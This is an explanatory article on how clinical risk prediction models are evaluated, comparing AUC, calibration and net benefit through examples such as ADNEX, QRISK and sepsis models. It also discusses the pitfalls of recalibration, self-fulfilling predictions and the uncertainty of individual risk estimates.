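Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, examined the abstracts of 44 papers on SCORE2 and QRISK3, two widely used scores for cardiovascular risk. Of these, 96% reported the AUC, and 22% gave numbers for calibration. Two-thirds described calibration in words, sometimes as vaguely as "satisfactory", and 26% did not mention it. Some of the full papers may have included more about calibration, but abstracts show which results the researchers considered most important.

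Van Dalen also simulated what AUC a model would get if every risk it predicted were correct. The simulation assigned each of 100,000 people a risk, then used that probability to determine at random whether the person had the event. When the risks followed a normal distribution around 50%, the AUC was only 0.67, which many researchers would call poor or moderate. It was 0.83 when the risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and 0.93 when most were close to 0% or 100%.

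This is why the same score can have an excellent AUC in adults aged 19 to 80 and a poor one in those aged 70 to 80. A low AUC therefore doesn't prove that a model's risk estimates are wrong.

Van Dalen goes too far, however, in concluding that normally distributed risks can never give an AUC above 0.67 and that tools with a higher AUC are less accurate. That limit applies to the spread of risks in the simulation, and better predictors can widen the spread. Suppose 20% of patients have an event. A model that gives everyone a risk of 20% is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.5. If a new blood test divides the patients into two equal groups with risks of 10% and 30%, the model using it is also calibrated and has an AUC of 0.66. A better test that divided them into equal groups with risks of 0% and 40% would raise the AUC to 0.81, again with perfect calibration.

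In reply to a similar objection, Van Dalen argues that whether someone develops heart disease over ten years is partly chance, so no model could give everyone a risk of 0% or 100%. That is surely right, but it doesn't establish how close SCORE2 or QRISK3 already is to the best a model could do.

### What the guidance asks for

The guide that used ADNEX as its example appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Van Smeden and his coauthors assess 32 measures of performance and recommend that researchers report four items:

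- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, with a decision curve, which shows it across a range of thresholds
- a plot of the predicted risks of patients with the event and of those without it

The last item shows how widely the risks are spread, which readers need to know to interpret an AUC. Van Dalen independently recommends reporting the distribution of risks.

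In the preprint, Van Calster and colleagues judged the measures by two standards. A measure should be proper, meaning that incorrect risk estimates can't score better on average than the true risks. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or fully account for the harms of each kind of mistake. Seventeen measures met both standards and 14 met one. Only the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, met neither.

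The first standard matters because accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, can rank a wrong model above a correct one. Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%, and doctors treat anyone whose risk is at least 10%. A correct model flags all 100 and is right for 20 of them, so its accuracy is 20%. A model that wrongly gives everyone a risk of 5% flags nobody and has an accuracy of 80%. Net benefit ranks the correct model higher, at 0.11 compared with 0 for the wrong one.

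The guide also rejects the common argument that the AUC is misleading when events are rare. Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged patients who have the event against the share of events that the model finds. Van Calster and colleagues object that this measure does not directly account for patients whom the model correctly leaves untreated, and that it changes with how common the event is.

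Other guidance makes calibration part of assessing a study. TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, recommends measures of both discrimination and calibration, according to the covid-19 review. It now has a version for AI, TRIPOD+AI. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), again with van Smeden as last author, updates PROBAST, the checklist that the covid-19 reviewers used, for models built with either regression or AI. Bašković and Pogorelić used both new versions to appraise the appendicitis studies and cited missing calibration as one reason for concern about a study's analysis.

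*TRIAGE*, a reporting framework from February 2026, asks researchers to name and justify their measures of discrimination, calibration and clinical utility. But it gives the Brier score as an example of a calibration measure, which can lead to a known mistake. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers found lower Brier scores among patients with the event after undersampling and concluded that the predicted risks had improved. But undersampling had raised everyone's predicted risk, which lowers the Brier score of patients who have the event whether or not the risks are right.

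### Risks from language models

Calibration is harder to check in large language models. Bašković and Pogorelić point out that these models often answer in free text instead of a single probability, and that their answers can change with the wording of the question or from one run to the next. A calibration plot may then be impossible. A separate guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, covers how to report studies of these models.

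If a language model gives a percentage, researchers can compare it with patients' outcomes, as they would for any other model. They would need to ask the question several times, using the same wording each time, since a patient who gets 10% in one run and 30% in the next could fall on either side of a 20% threshold. Bašković and Pogorelić want calibrated probabilities, prospective tests and evidence of benefit in real care before doctors trust claims that language models can diagnose appendicitis or choose its treatment.

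## What good calibration does not show

A model can be well calibrated without helping doctors decide whom to treat. A model that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated, but doctors who followed it would treat either everybody or nobody, depending on their threshold for treatment, and they could do that without a model.

### Ranking is harder to repair

A skeptic could say that the 2019 paper addresses the easier problem. A new intercept and slope corrected ADNEX's risks, but they can't fix a model that ranks patients poorly. The developers of such a model would need better predictors, which may mean a new test or a new study. On this view, researchers are right to look at the AUC first.

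Van Calster and colleagues call discrimination important too, and they never suggested dropping the AUC. They add that calibration matters especially when a model is meant to support decisions, even if it discriminates only moderately, as models for breast cancer do.

Recalibration is also easy only for a hospital that knows which of its own patients had the event and has enough patients who did. In a May 2026 talk, *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, Steyerberg advised having more than 100 events just to estimate the average risk. With 100 events among 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for that risk still runs from 8% to 12%.

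Many hospitals will never collect that much data. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Against reflexive recalibration* that about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, often with fewer than five beds. They argue that testing a sepsis model separately in each one would take too much time and money. A small hospital using a model with a high AUC but inaccurate risk estimates may therefore be unable to correct them, or even to notice the error.

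### Useful despite wrong risks

ADNEX underestimated the risk of cancer across nearly its whole range, yet doctors could still have made better decisions with it than without it. At the usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery, Van Calster and colleagues found that it flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 with benign tumors. Its net benefit was:

414/894 − (164/894) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

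Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of:

434/894 − (460/894) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428

Compared with operating on everyone, using ADNEX would have spared 296 women with benign tumors the more extensive operation, but it would have missed 20 cancers. At a 10% threshold, one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the 20 missed cancers offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations.

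| Strategy at a 10% threshold | Women with cancer flagged | Women with benign tumors flagged | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery for all | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Original ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Recalibrated ADNEX | 427 | 269 | 0.444 |

Recalibration would have changed the advice for 118 women but would hardly have changed net benefit. Of these women, 13 (11%) had cancer, which is close to the risk at which doctors are supposed to be indifferent between the two operations.

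Larger calibration errors would have mattered more. If ADNEX's risk estimates had been 100 times too low, it would have flagged nobody, and using it would have been far worse than operating on everyone.

In 2016, Van Calster and colleagues proved that moderate calibration prevents "harmful" decisions, but they call decisions harmful only if their net benefit is below that of treating everyone or treating no one. Individual patients can still be worse off, like the 20 women whose cancers ADNEX would have missed. A model can also meet this standard and do worse than doctors' existing practice, which is rarely to treat everyone or no one. Even a model that gives every patient the average risk meets it, because its net benefit always equals that of the better of those two policies.

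Moderate calibration therefore guarantees only a minimum of usefulness, and models that have it can differ a lot in how useful they are. In one of the 2016 simulations, a badly calibrated model did worse than treating everyone or no one at some thresholds. Recalibration fixed this, but the true model still had a higher net benefit. ADNEX reached that minimum usefulness without being well calibrated.

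### When doctors act on a prediction

ADNEX predicts whether a tumor is malignant, and surgery doesn't change that, so doctors can act on the prediction without altering the outcome. In prognosis, doctors often act to change the outcome. A prognostic model is built from what happened to past patients under the care they received, so its predicted risks may be accurate only under that care.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home. The model predicted low risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals had often treated them intensively and they had done well. Treating them at home would have taken away the care that made their risk low.

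Another example is a cardiovascular model from New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes the entry for medication to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. This is no reason for her to stop taking the drug, because doctors had probably prescribed it to people whose risk was already higher for reasons the model leaves out, such as past episodes of high blood pressure. Even if both percentages are perfectly calibrated, the difference between them does not measure the drug's effect.

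A model can have a good AUC even when it has caused harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a medical center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. It decides to keep the treatment for patients who are likely to live longest, and uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy, although they benefit more from it because their tumors respond better.

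Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors survive for six months, compared with 40% of those with fast-growing tumors, and the model's AUC is 0.60. When the center stops treating fast-growing tumors, survival among those patients falls to 25% and the AUC rises to 0.68, because the difference in survival between the groups has grown.

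A calibration check would catch this mistake, since the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. But a model that had helped would also fail the check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for every type of patient, either the treatment has stayed the same or the change in treatment has had no effect on the outcome. If doctors change a group's treatment and the treatment works, the proportion of events in that group changes, but the model still predicts the old proportion.

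The proof covers a deliberately simple case with one predictor, one treatment and one outcome, each of them yes-or-no. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterward, they treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

In real clinics, many kinds of patients can share a predicted risk, so a new treatment could help some and hurt others without changing the overall proportion who have the outcome. If sicker patients started arriving, their worse outcomes could hide a benefit. A model can also be useful without changing anyone's treatment, for example by helping patients plan.

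In practice, someone may mistakenly "correct" a model that is working. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 people each have a 20% ten-year risk of an event without treatment. The treatment threshold is 20%, so doctors give all of them a drug that cuts the risk to 15%. Ten years later, 150 people have had the event, when 200 would have had it without the drug.

The model correctly predicted a 20% risk without the drug, and doctors prevented 50 events by acting on that prediction. The observed-to-expected ratio for this group is now 0.75 and the calibration intercept is about −0.35, which usually indicate that a model overestimates risk. An analyst who recalibrated the model would lower the predicted risk to 15%. The next 1,000 people like these would then fall below the treatment threshold and not get the drug, and 200 of them would have the event. *Model updating after interventions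 paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) is about this problem.

In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues advise hospitals to keep monitoring their models and to consider updating any that are poorly calibrated. They list changes in treatment among the causes of poor calibration, but they don't warn that doctors may have changed the treatment because of the model, a possibility that complicates their advice.

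Swaminathan and colleagues quote the 2019 paper's advice on updating as an example of "reflexive recalibration", meaning that researchers adjust a model without asking why its risks are wrong. This is a little harsh, since the advice is only to consider updating, but they are right that researchers should look for the cause first. One model of chronic cardiometabolic disease, built on data from 1989 to 2005, overestimated risk in a study that ran from 2004 to 2012, partly because more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs by then. The researchers adjusted the intercept. That may give the right average risk for people who receive the newer care, but a doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the risk without one.

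Van Geloven and colleagues therefore want models to predict a patient's risk under each treatment option. In the invented case, such a model would predict a risk of 20% without the drug and 15% with it, and neither figure would need correcting when doctors began prescribing the drug. These models are harder to build. Randomized trials provide the cleanest data, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. With ordinary medical records, researchers have to account for why some patients got the treatment and others didn't.

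To find out whether a model improves care, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster randomized trials, in which randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model and the others do not. Researchers then compare the outcomes of the two groups' patients. Comparing patients before and after a model's introduction is less reliable because other parts of their care may have changed at the same time. Hospitals could hardly run a randomized trial for every update, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave open how to plan for monitoring and updating models safely.

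### One patient, two calibrated risks

Calibration describes groups of patients, so two calibrated models can disagree about the same person. Suppose age and a blood test divide patients into four groups of equal size, with these risks:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| Younger | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 10% | 20% |

A model that uses only age predicts a risk of 30% for older patients and 10% for younger ones. A model that uses only the test predicts 30% for patients with a positive result and 10% for those with a negative one. Both models are calibrated and have an AUC of 0.66. But for an older patient with a negative test, the age model predicts 30% and the test model 10%, so at a 20% threshold treatment would be recommended only under the age model. A model with both predictors would predict 15% for this patient, and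 adding another predictor could change the figure again.

Everyone belongs to many groups, and the event is more common in some than in others. This is called the reference class problem. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg, Van Calster, Wynants and colleagues (2025) conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. To measure how far predictions for the same patient can vary, they trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant and applied all of them to the same 100 women from Leuven.

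The models all used the same six predictors. They came from 594 combinations of modeling method, way of defining and handling the data, and hospital (Leuven, Rome or Malmö), each repeated on 100 random training samples. The team then repeated this with larger samples drawn from synthetic data modeled on real patients. For each woman, they measured the range that contained the middle 95% of her predicted risks.

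| What varied | Training patients | Mean AUC | Average 95% range for one woman | Models disagreeing with the majority at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 22 points | 6% |
| Training sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 4 points | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 | 46 points | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.93 | 39 points | 11% |

Larger samples nearly eliminated the variation that came from sampling, but they barely reduced the rest. The average AUC and calibration were similar throughout.

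Those averages include some poor models, though. Even with 10,000 training patients, AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were badly calibrated or worse than useless for decisions. Part of the 39-point range therefore comes from models that would have failed a good validation. But the team always used the same six predictors, and varying them would probably have widened the range.

Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found similar disagreement between models of heart disease risk, using the records of 3.8 million patients in England. A model with the same predictors as QRISK2 gave some women a ten-year risk of 9% to 10%. A fuller model gave 95% of these women risks between 4.4% and 16.3%, although the models discriminated almost equally well. England's threshold for offering statins was 10%, so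 many patients' treatment could depend on the choice of model.

The largest cause of the disagreement was that the fuller model accounted for the fall in heart disease over time. A model that leaves out this fall will tend to overestimate risk today, and a calibration check on recent patients could reveal that. So the disagreement in this study, too, is probably larger than it would be between two models that are well calibrated today.

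Barreñada and colleagues reply that a model is worth using if doctors make better decisions on average with it, even if its predictions for individuals are uncertain and an equally useful model would sometimes recommend the opposite. Steyerberg likewise calls for great caution with individual risks but holds that decisions are better with them than without. This is a good defense of using a model to set treatment policy, but it is less help to the IVF couple in the 2019 paper, who want to know their own chance of having a baby. A calibrated 30% is the success rate among couples the model treats as similar to them, and another calibrated model might group them with different couples.

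Van Smeden and his coauthors think developers should at least show how uncertain each prediction is. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model built on only 500 heart attack patients, 35 of whom died. It gave one patient a 24% risk of dying within 30 days, with a 95% uncertainty interval from about 8% to 58%. Such intervals usually reflect only the limited size of the training sample, so a model built on a very large data set can have narrow intervals and still give a patient a different risk than other good models do.

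Riley and colleagues do not want doctors to give every patient an interval, because some may find it confusing or upsetting. But the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know about the uncertainty. One member remembered a consultant giving a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been.
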